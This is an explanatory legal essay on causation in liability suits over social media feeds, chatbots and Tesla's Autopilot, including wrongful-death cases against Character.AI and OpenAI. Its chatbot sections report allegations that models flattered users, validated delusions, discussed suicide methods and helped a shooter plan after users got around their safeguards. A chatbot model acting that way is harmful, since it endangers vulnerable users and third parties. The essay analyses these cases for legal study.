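Both companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026), YouTube argued that likes, notifications and curated feeds are forms of speech, and that the evidence did not justify punitive damages. Kuhl denied the motions on 9 June, leaving the full award in place. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement by Kaley's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center, quotes Kuhl's finding that there was enough evidence for a jury to consider Instagram's design a substantial factor. The judge could find this without agreeing with the jury.

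Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube filed one on 13 July (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). Meta expects to win on Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. If the appeal court accepts either argument, it could reverse the verdict without considering whether feeds cause depression.

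A parallel group of lawsuits is before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in the federal court for northern California. The Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she excluded three opinions from two of the companies' experts. The experts therefore could not tell the jury in the first federal trial, brought by a Kentucky school district, that social media is harmless to children. In July she let a damages expert testify for 29 states suing Meta, according to Law360. Neither ruling supplies the proof of causation that an individual claimant needs.

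Federal judges should in theory examine experts more closely than Kuhl did, because they must apply the amended Rule 702. In 2023 a federal judge in New York excluded experts who had analysed autism and attention deficit disorder together in a case about the painkiller acetaminophen. Kuhl declined to follow that decision, partly because the claimants before her alleged a wide range of overlapping harms. Hollingsworth LLP, a firm that often defends manufacturers, complains in *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) that some federal courts still leave questions of reliability to juries. An expert who treats all platforms and all disorders as one subject may therefore have a better chance of being allowed to testify in a Los Angeles state court than in some federal ones.

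Governments can sometimes avoid having to prove that a product harmed a particular person. The day before Kaley's verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, according to Crowell's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). That equals 75,000 violations at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each. The state did not have to trace any one child's depression to Instagram.

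### Feeds and chatbots

A person who sues a chatbot's developer in California over a psychological injury can use several parts of Kaley's case. Research on a whole class of products may be admissible, a troubled childhood does not defeat the claim, and a jury may divide responsibility for the harm between two companies without a formula.

The scientific evidence is harder to transfer to chatbots, because a recommendation feed mostly selects and arranges what other people have made, while a chatbot writes its own replies. Kuhl's experts could draw on more than a decade of studies, and grouped the platforms because their features were very similar. Chatbots are less alike, and developers replace their models every few months. A study that follows teenagers for two years would average over many versions, some much safer than others, so it would provide little evidence about the version a particular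 claimant used.

Section 230 should be less of an obstacle in chatbot cases, because it protects companies from liability for other people's content, whereas a chatbot's replies come from the developer's own model. Jurors could then consider what the chatbot wrote. If the developer or the user has kept the conversations, an expert can point to the message that came before an injury, which nobody could do with years of scrolling. If someone used two chatbots, the transcripts would also give jurors a firmer basis than hours of use for dividing responsibility between the developers.

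Engineers can run part of the experiment that Bagot could not find. They can send a model the same messages with a feature, such as memory of earlier conversations, switched on and then off, and compare the replies to see whether the feature changes what the model writes. Finding out whether the changed replies harm people requires studies of users, and researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal teenagers to the version they suspect is worse.

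## The lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

Families who sue over a death linked to a chatbot often have a word-for-word record of what the product wrote before the harm, which Kaley lacked. They have sued OpenAI and Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI app, over suicides, a killing within a family and two mass shootings. Judges have let several of the suits proceed, but none of the rulings described here finds that a chatbot caused a death. The judges either assumed the claimants' allegations were true or dealt only with procedure.

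### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, many of them with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had become dependent on the app, fallen in love with the character and taken its replies as encouragement to die. She blamed the app's design. It did not check users' ages, and some of its characters claimed to be real people or therapists.

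In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let all but one of Garcia's claims proceed. She held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, and that they were able to control that risk. She treated the app as a product for complaints about its design, but not for complaints about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

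On the failure-to-warn claim, Conway relied on Garcia's allegation that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Garcia would have had to prove that at trial. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman asks whether a parent who did not use the app would have seen a warning.

Separating design from ideas makes causation harder to prove. Garcia's best evidence was what the character wrote, but her product claim had to concern how the company built the app. Conway connected the two, in a passage quoted by the law firm Winston & Strawn, by saying that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". A jury would therefore have had to accept that a different design would have prevented the conversations and that Setzer would have lived without them. An age check might have kept a 14-year-old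 out, unless he lied about his age. Goldman considers the distinction between design and ideas illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

Garcia also sued Google, alleging that the model behind the app came from Google. Under American product law, the maker of a part is normally liable for harm from someone else's finished product only if the part itself is defective, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology, helped integrate its models into the app and supplied the cloud computing.

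Google argued that the plaintiff had not identified any Google component in the app. Conway let the claim proceed anyway, along with a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies. In allowing the second claim, Conway cited warnings from Google employees in 2021 that users might read too much into a chatbot's words. Google said afterwards that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

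Goldman fears that any company that lets others build on its model could now be strictly liable for what they build. Garcia's allegations were narrower, describing a company that had taken part in the integration. In the clinic case, a model developer that sold access on standard terms could say it had no part in designing the triage assistant. That defence would be much weaker if its engineers had helped the software firm adapt the model for ranking chest pain. Either way, the patient could argue that the model itself was defective.

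In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no court will test these allegations in her case. Several other families with similar suits also agreed to settle. The ruling still gives claimants an example of what they have to allege against an upstream developer, but it provides no evidence of what Google contributed to Setzer's death.

### The San Francisco cases

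OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and offers the chatbot to the public, so it cannot blame a separate deployer. On 3 February, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 suits against the company in San Francisco. The lawyers who requested the grouping described eight of the suits, all involving the same version of ChatGPT. They blamed its memory of earlier conversations, its human-like manner and its tendency to agree with users, known as sycophancy.

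Five of the eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Four of the claims also rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. To apply the word "deliberately", a court must decide whose state of mind counts when a model writes the words, as it must for "knowingly" in the hacking suit against OpenAI.

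The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at age 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT turned from a homework helper into a "confidant and therapist", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports. They also allege that it discussed suicide methods with him, and that OpenAI could have stopped such conversations, as it does when users ask for copyrighted material.

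In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said that he had misused the product and got around its safeguards, that its terms required under-18s to have a parent's consent, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Prior illness, like Kaley's troubles at home, does not by itself defeat the claim, but it makes the but-for test harder to meet because the parents must show that their son would probably have survived without the replies. The referrals show that the safeguard often worked, but the parents can answer that their claim concerns the replies in which it failed. A jury would need to read those replies in sequence. As for misuse, it is very easy to foresee that a teenager will ignore an age limit.

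Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects causation to be the deciding issue in the negligence and wrongful death claims, and expects the outcomes to depend heavily on each case's facts. Murphy did not consider causation before pausing the cases until another judge could take charge of the group, which has kept growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more private claimants and eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, so they, like New Mexico in its case against Meta, may not have to prove what caused any particular death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that, as of 1 December, it was still unclear whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible in the families' cases.

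### One set of conversations and two deaths

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Both estates have sued. They allege that the chatbot agreed with his belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him, and that its memory feature carried the delusions from one conversation to the next, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

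Adams's heirs sued in state court, and their case is one of the 12 in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reports that they are also suing Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner. The heirs allege that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o although it knew that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. Unlike the claim against Google, which concerns a component, this one concerns a decision. To prove causation, the heirs would have to show that OpenAI would have delayed or changed the model if Microsoft had objected.

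Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, where OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the case or wait for the state case. He refused on 13 April 2026. He wrote that the question of whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death "is not necessarily coextensive with" whether it caused Soelberg's suicide (quoted in The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He added that a claim for failure to warn depends on which dangers the company knew about, and that OpenAI might have known more about self-harm than about violence.

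Seeborg was deciding only whether two courts could proceed at once, but his point applies to the evidence too. A jury could find that replies describing Adams as a threat contributed to her death. The same jury might think her son killed himself because of what he had just done, in which case the chatbot contributed to his suicide indirectly, by contributing to the killing. OpenAI can point to his illness in both cases, but his misuse of ChatGPT will be harder to use against his mother's heirs, because they say she never used it.

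### Two shootings and the duty to warn

After a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, the widow of one victim sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack and helped him plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she responded that the First Amendment does not protect the company. No ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case has been reported.

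OpenAI knew more about the second attacker. In June 2025 it flagged and banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after she described scenes of gun violence. Staff discussed calling the police but decided against it. She opened a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people, including her mother, her brother and five students at the local secondary school, and then herself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

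Families filed the first seven suits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting in San Francisco in April, alleging negligence and a defective product (Michigan Public, 2026). There are now dozens, and British Columbia has sued too. OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in the province, where the witnesses are and where local policing, mental health care and gun laws are at issue (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The families' suits combine two causal claims that need different proof.

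One claim the families would have to prove is that a call to the police in June would have prevented the shooting nearly eight months later. Suppose there was a 60 percent chance that the police would have found grounds to act, and a 50 percent chance that their action would have stopped the attack. The chance that a call would have saved the victims would then be 30 percent. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), one of the California cases that Ayanian cites, an appeal court refused damages for a missed cancer diagnosis where the patient had already had less than an even chance of survival. The families would therefore need evidence about what the police already knew and how they had treated similar reports.

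The families must also show that OpenAI had a duty to call. California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies having a therapist's duty. The same court's decision in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) supports OpenAI, because it held that pastors who counselled a suicidal man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. The families' best answer is that OpenAI had already identified the danger, reviewed it and acted on it by banning the account.

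The families' other claim is that ChatGPT's replies helped bring about the attack. A duty to call the police matters much less to this claim, because it concerns what OpenAI's own product wrote. The families quote conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly helped her get around its safeguards. In a court filing that became public in a less redacted form on 7 December, OpenAI accuses them of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

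Those totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many requests she made and what ChatGPT wrote when it did not refuse. They also help the families in one respect, because each of the 1,800 refusals means the system had detected something wrong. Whether anyone at OpenAI saw this on the second account is a separate factual question. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has not yet ruled on whether the families have a valid claim.

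### When someone else acts last

In all of these cases a person made the final decision, and the defence will argue that this decision was the real cause. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court decision, a suicide generally breaks the chain of causation if the person understood the act and could have resisted it. A negligent defendant can still be liable if the negligence produced an impulse that the person could not control. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the family need only show that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. A family that can prove only carelessness therefore needs psychiatric evidence that the person could not control the impulse, which is hard to establish because no doctor can now examine them.

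Companies can also cite *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which parents sued over the suicide of a 19-year-old who had been listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. The appeal court rejected the claim, partly because Osbourne had not interacted with particular listeners or urged them on. That reason hardly applies to a chatbot, which writes each reply for one person, often after that person has described their state of mind.

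A criminal case from Massachusetts is more helpful to families. In 2017 a judge convicted Michelle Carter of manslaughter over her boyfriend's suicide, which happened when she was a teenager. She had sent him many messages urging him to die, but the judge relied on a phone call near the end, in which she told him to go on after he had stopped. His stopping was evidence of what he might have done without her words. An expert could search a chat log for a similar moment, when the user wrote about waiting or telling a parent, and check how the chatbot replied.

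In the shooting cases, the claimants must show that the developer could have foreseen the crime. Van Rootselaar's banned account is strong evidence of that, and the Florida widow will need something comparable. The California statute that bars companies from blaming an AI's autonomy still lets them blame the user.

### What the logs prove

| Question | What a log can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
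| Which product was involved? | The account, the time and usually the model version | Whether the person also used another chatbot |
| What did it write? | The exact words, including refusals | Whether the quoted passages are typical of the whole |
| Did the developer know? | Automatic flags and any review by staff | Whether anyone should have acted on them |
| Did the person believe it? | What the person wrote back | Whether the person was sincere, joking or writing fiction |
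| Did it change what the person did? | The order and timing of events | What the person would have done otherwise |

Logs are far better evidence for identification than anything available to the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026. For the last two questions, claimants need evidence from outside the log. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died, are among those who sued in October. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. One of Mathias's paintings had a sentence on the back about how "the flourishing mind suffers".

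If an unusual phrase from a boy's chats with a chatbot also appears in his painting, that is good evidence that the conversations influenced him, provided that the chat came first and the chatbot introduced the phrase. Dates can show which came first, and the chat log can show who introduced the phrase. The painting would still not show that the conversations caused his death, since an idea can matter to someone without being the reason for what he does.

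Both sides also use logs to compare a person's behaviour before and after OpenAI changed ChatGPT. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines' lawyers at Edelson PC allege that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm in February 2025, and that Adam went from sending a few dozen messages a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. By contrast, OpenAI says that after updates in autumn 2025, Van Rootselaar complained about the new version, said she would use another AI model, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 percent.

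Neither comparison is conclusive, because the person was changing as well as the product. Adam might have written more because he was becoming more ill. Van Rootselaar's reduced use would weaken the claim that ChatGPT influenced her in the last months before the attack, but it raises the possibility that another developer's model did. If she did switch, that developer's logs are also relevant, and somebody would have to identify the company and request them.

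### Who holds the logs, and who may see them

Adam Raine's parents could read the conversations in his account. Adams's heirs were in a weaker position because the account belonged to Soelberg, the man who killed her. He had posted hours of video of himself scrolling through his chats, but those excerpts contained no discussion of killing her or himself. The heirs say that OpenAI refused to give them the full history. Its contents could greatly strengthen or weaken their case on causation.

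Even a family with access to the account sees only part of the record. The developer holds the automatic flags, any reviewers' notes and the record of which version was running. It may also have deleted some of the conversations. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, so a claimant has to ask quickly for the chats to be preserved.

The most extensive dispute over chat records arose in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users. The obligation ended that September. The judge later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. If courts can require this for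 a copyright claim, preserving one dead person's conversations should be easier to justify.

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the families already had the shooter's ChatGPT logs, and the dispute was whether the public could see them. On 3 December 2026, Corley refused to seal them as a whole, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. Corley allowed redactions of guidance on making weapons, and also of references to third parties, according to Bot Mutiny. The complete logs stay sealed for now while the parties work out a narrower proposal.

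OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts what communications companies may disclose and often lets them refuse civil subpoenas for the content of messages. If the Act covers chatbots, a victim such as Adams, who never held the account, might be unable to get the logs from the developer without the consent of the user or the user's estate. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, but she was ruling on secrecy, so another judge could still reach a different conclusion in a case where a company refuses to hand over logs.

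### Replaying a conversation 1,000 times

A log shows that a model gave a harmful reply, but not whether a different version would have given it. To test this, an engineer can send the conversation that preceded the reply to the version the person used and to its predecessor, 1,000 times each. Clinicians then grade the replies without knowing which version wrote them. The test has to be repeated because models choose their words partly at random, so a single safe reply would prove almost nothing.

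Suppose the clinicians find 30 harmful replies from the deployed version and 6 from its predecessor. The fraction of attributable risk is then 1 − 6/30, so the change of version accounts for 80 percent of the risk of such a reply. Because the counts are small, the 95 percent range is wide, from about 52 to 92 percent. With only 100 runs of each version, the expected counts would be 3 and fewer than 1, and chance could easily explain the difference.

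The 80 percent applies to the harmful reply, not to the death. Suppose that of every 1,000 people in a similar crisis, 10 would die after a safe reply and 12 after a harmful one. The harmful reply then accounts for 2 of the 12 deaths, or 17 percent. The change of version therefore accounts for 80 percent of that 17 percent, or about 13 percent of deaths after a harmful reply. For that share to exceed half, a harmful reply would have to multiply the risk of death by more than about 2.7. Replays can't measure that multiple, because it depends on people, not the model. Evidence about the individual, such as a moment of hesitation before the reply, might still persuade a jury.

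The result also depends on what the engineer counts. Over a long relationship, a user may send 200 messages as risky as the one in the test. If the replies are independent, the deployed version will write at least one harmful reply in 99.8 percent of such relationships, and the predecessor in 70 percent. If one harmful reply is enough to cause the damage, the change of version accounts for only about 30 percent of the risk. If the damage comes from repetition, it is better to compare the number of harmful replies, about six from the deployed version and about one from the predecessor, which favours the family. A psychiatrist would have to explain which of these accounts fits the person who died.

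Replaying a user's whole relationship with the chatbot is more difficult. A safer first reply would have led the user to write something different, so the recorded messages soon stop making sense as answers to the predecessor. An engineer can have another model play the user, but a lawyer will ask how anyone knows that the real user would have answered that way. Testing one reply at a time avoids this problem, but the earlier conversation contains the deployed version's own replies, and the predecessor may continue in their tone. This would probably make the predecessor look worse than it was, and so understate the effect of the change.

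Saved memory causes a similar problem. ChatGPT can draw on notes about the user and on earlier chats, so the same message may get a different reply from an account with no history. The engineer needs the memory as it was that day, but the user or the software may have changed it since. If a copy survives, replaying the messages with and without it would test whether memory, the feature that Soelberg's estate blames, affected the replies.

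Old models may also be unavailable. OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly before removing it from ChatGPT in February 2026. It reversed one update in April 2025 within days because the model had become too flattering. Testing the wrong version could therefore mislead a jury for or against the company. The engineer needs the exact version, along with its hidden instructions and safety filters, and only the company has all of these. A court order to preserve the logs will not be enough unless it also covers the model, instructions and filters.

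In a negligence claim, the relevant comparison is the same model with the precaution that a careful company would have added. The predecessor is a real product, so it shows that a safer design was feasible, but it may have been defective too and may not be the right comparison. The company will prefer to compare its model with whatever the user would have used instead, such as a competitor's chatbot. Engineers can replay the conversation on that chatbot as well. If it writes harmful replies just as often, the family will find it harder to meet the but-for test.

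## The Tesla Autopilot verdict and how jurors divide fault

After dark on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver has to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

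Her family and Angulo sued Tesla and settled separately with McGee. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict*. It held McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. This was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) notes. Unlike the jurors in Kaley's case, who divided responsibility between two companies, the jurors in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to divide it between a developer and a user.

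### Three missing features and an advertisement

Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before the trial, Fortune (2025) reported. That left defective design and failure to warn. The plaintiffs said Tesla should have included three features:

- geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road
- a camera to check that he was watching the road, where Tesla's system only checked for hands on the wheel
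- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

They also argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, which led drivers to stop paying attention. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes a 2016 commercial in which a Tesla appeared to drive itself. The commercial told viewers that the person behind the wheel was "only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. But Bloom also criticized the plaintiffs' lawyers for taking some statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, out of context.

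Tesla says that McGee neither read nor followed its warnings. This is a good defense against the claim that the manual should have been clearer, because he would not have read a better manual either. It is weaker against the design claim, since a camera-triggered alarm works on people who skip the manual.

### The data in the wreck

When a Tesla crashes, its computer packs the sensor records into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the file into a video of what the car's systems detected and did. The plaintiffs began asking for this data in May 2023. Tesla gave them camera footage and some logs but maintained that it had never received the snapshot.

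The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains how the plaintiffs found the snapshot. The Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. Their experts recovered the entire snapshot and discovered that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcript, reports that the car uploaded the snapshot within about three minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy.

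Tesla said it had searched its servers under two identification numbers and found nothing. The plaintiffs accused it of hiding the file and trying to destroy it, and asked Bloom to rule in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proven. She refused because she saw too little evidence that Tesla had acted on purpose, and because the plaintiffs had the data three months before the trial. But she found that Tesla had been negligent and ordered it to pay the costs of the dispute. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* wrongly attributes a harsher finding to her, of "willful" violations. A different judge made that finding in another case against Tesla, as Electrek had itself reported.

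According to the plaintiffs, the recovered logs showed that the car's radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers about 91 feet a second, so the system had almost four seconds before reaching the SUV. Hard braking on a dry road stops a car from that speed in roughly 160 feet, so the car could have stopped in time if the system had recognized the danger and braked at once. The radar reading does not show that the system could have recognized the danger, because radar also detects signs and parked cars that a vehicle will pass safely.

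The plaintiffs could check Tesla's account only because the police had kept the hardware. Insurers often write off badly damaged cars, and the evidence is lost with them. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises owners to have the insurer hold the car until they know what happened. A family suing over a chatbot has no wreck to preserve. If the developer searches its servers and says it found nothing, the family may have no other copy of the data to check that claim against.

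### A third of $129 million

The jury set the damages at $59 million for the death of Benavides Leon and $70 million for Angulo's injuries, or $129 million in all. Tesla owes 33 percent of each sum ($19.47 million and $23.1 million), or $42.57 million in total. The remaining $86.43 million is McGee's share. Each percentage point of fault is therefore worth $1.29 million.

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. These damages required clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a higher standard than compensatory damages require. They make up most of the money at stake in the appeal.

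| Outcome | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment as it stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |
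| Joint and several liability, with the same punitive award | Up to $129 million | $200 million | Up to $329 million |

Joint and several liability would have helped the plaintiffs most if McGee had little money. Suppose he had paid $1 million to settle. Under several liability, the plaintiffs would collect that and Tesla's $42.57 million, or about a third of their loss. Under joint and several liability, Tesla would normally have to pay the remaining $128 million. Some states apply that rule only to defendants with more than half of the fault, so it would not have applied to Tesla there. California's mixed rule would probably have changed nothing, because it keeps several liability for non-economic losses such as pain and suffering, and Tesla describes the whole award as non-economic.

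Tesla's 33 percent share of the fault may also affect the punitive damages. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation. Bloom used the full $129 million as the base, which would allow $387 million, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla. The Chamber says the base should be Tesla's own share. It relies on *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), in which Florida's Supreme Court compared punitive damages with what the defendant owed after the reduction for fault. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the same limit if the appeal court doesn't reverse the verdict. On their reading, each percentage point of fault a jury moves from a driver to a carmaker adds $1.29 million in compensation and raises the cap by $3.87 million.

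Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, would go further and rule out punitive damages whenever someone else bears most of the fault. It also cites *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case. Bloom considered that case different because it concerned the pleadings. The Foundation replies that the claimant in *Banner* had already finished gathering evidence.

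### Was the driver the only cause?

On 20 February 2026, Bloom refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict. According to Bolado (2026), in *Tesla Can't Escape $243M Autopilot Crash Verdict*, she held that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's finding that Autopilot contributed to the crash, and that Tesla had offered no new arguments. She had to decide whether a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict, not whether 33 percent was the right figure. Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, where it was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

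In its motion to Bloom, Tesla (2025) called McGee the sole cause of the crash. He was speeding, with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. He also admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. That admission shows that his inattention was necessary for the crash, but not that it was the sole cause, because the defect may have been necessary too.

Tesla's attack on the experts is stronger. Tesla says they had no evidence, beyond their own belief, that a different design would have changed what McGee did, and that tests of the most advanced cars of 2019 showed none could have avoided the crash at his speed. Those tests are a serious problem for the claim about automatic braking, but they matter much less for geofencing and the camera, which would have worked earlier, by keeping Autopilot off or making McGee look up. But people also reach for their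 phones in ordinary cars, so to satisfy the but-for test on geofencing, the plaintiffs had to persuade the jury that McGee would have kept his eyes on the road if he had been steering the car himself.

The Washington Legal Foundation adds that a third party's reckless misuse breaks the chain of causation under Florida law. It compares the case with *Meador v. Apple* (2018), in which a federal appeals court refused to hold Apple liable for a crash caused by a driver distracted by an iPhone. The plaintiffs answer that Autopilot encourages drivers to stop watching the road. The comparison seems weak on this point, because a phone does not take over any of the driving. The Foundation also praises Tesla for studying how attentive Autopilot users were and for adding features to reduce misuse. This is a fair argument against punishing Tesla, but it also suggests that the misuse was foreseeable.

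The Chamber's main concern is incentives. The plaintiffs claimed only that a car with Autopilot needs geofencing and a camera, so Tesla might have avoided liability by leaving Autopilot out. Geistfeld's "perfection tax" is a similar worry. The Chamber also warns that a car that brakes for objects beside the road would sometimes brake for nothing and cause rear-end collisions. That is a real drawback of one of the three features. The broader argument overlooks that a system that does part of the driving can make the driver inattentive, and that a developer that profits from the system is well placed to reduce that danger.

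The plaintiffs' lead trial lawyer, Brett Schreiber, called Tesla's motion an attempt to reargue rulings Bloom had made before the trial. In Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, he said both Autopilot and Tesla's misrepresentations about it played an "integral role" in the crash.

### When jurors blame the machine

The Miami jurors could assign fault to McGee or Tesla but not to Autopilot. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what jurors do with blame they would rather put on the machine, through an experiment with 199 Americans recruited online. After learning simple versions of the legal tests for carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability, each participant judged two of four stories about generative AI: a fake kidnapping using a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and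 a loss of business data.

In the first phase, participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law turns percentages of fault into payments and could revise their answers while a calculator showed who would pay.

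Of the 190 participants whose first-phase answers passed a comprehension check, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. They did so most often for the leaked manuscript and the lost data, the two stories in which the deployer had also contributed to the harm. For the manuscript, three participants all began by assigning 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI, but gave quite different second answers. The last two columns below assume a loss of $100,000 and a user with no money.

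| Victim | Deployer | User | Victim collects under several liability | Victim collects under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The participant in the first row moved all of the AI's fault to the deployer. The second raised everyone's share in proportion, and the third cut the deployer's share and raised those of the other two parties.

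Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of fault ends up with the victim or the user. If the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73 percent. If everyone else's share may rise proportionally, leakage occurred in 26 of 95, or 27 percent. The lower figure is better evidence that people changed their minds about who was at fault, since a proportional rise leaves the other parties' relative shares unchanged. Victims lose money in both cases, though. Everyone received the same new instruction, so ordinary inconsistency between two answers may also explain some of the shifts.

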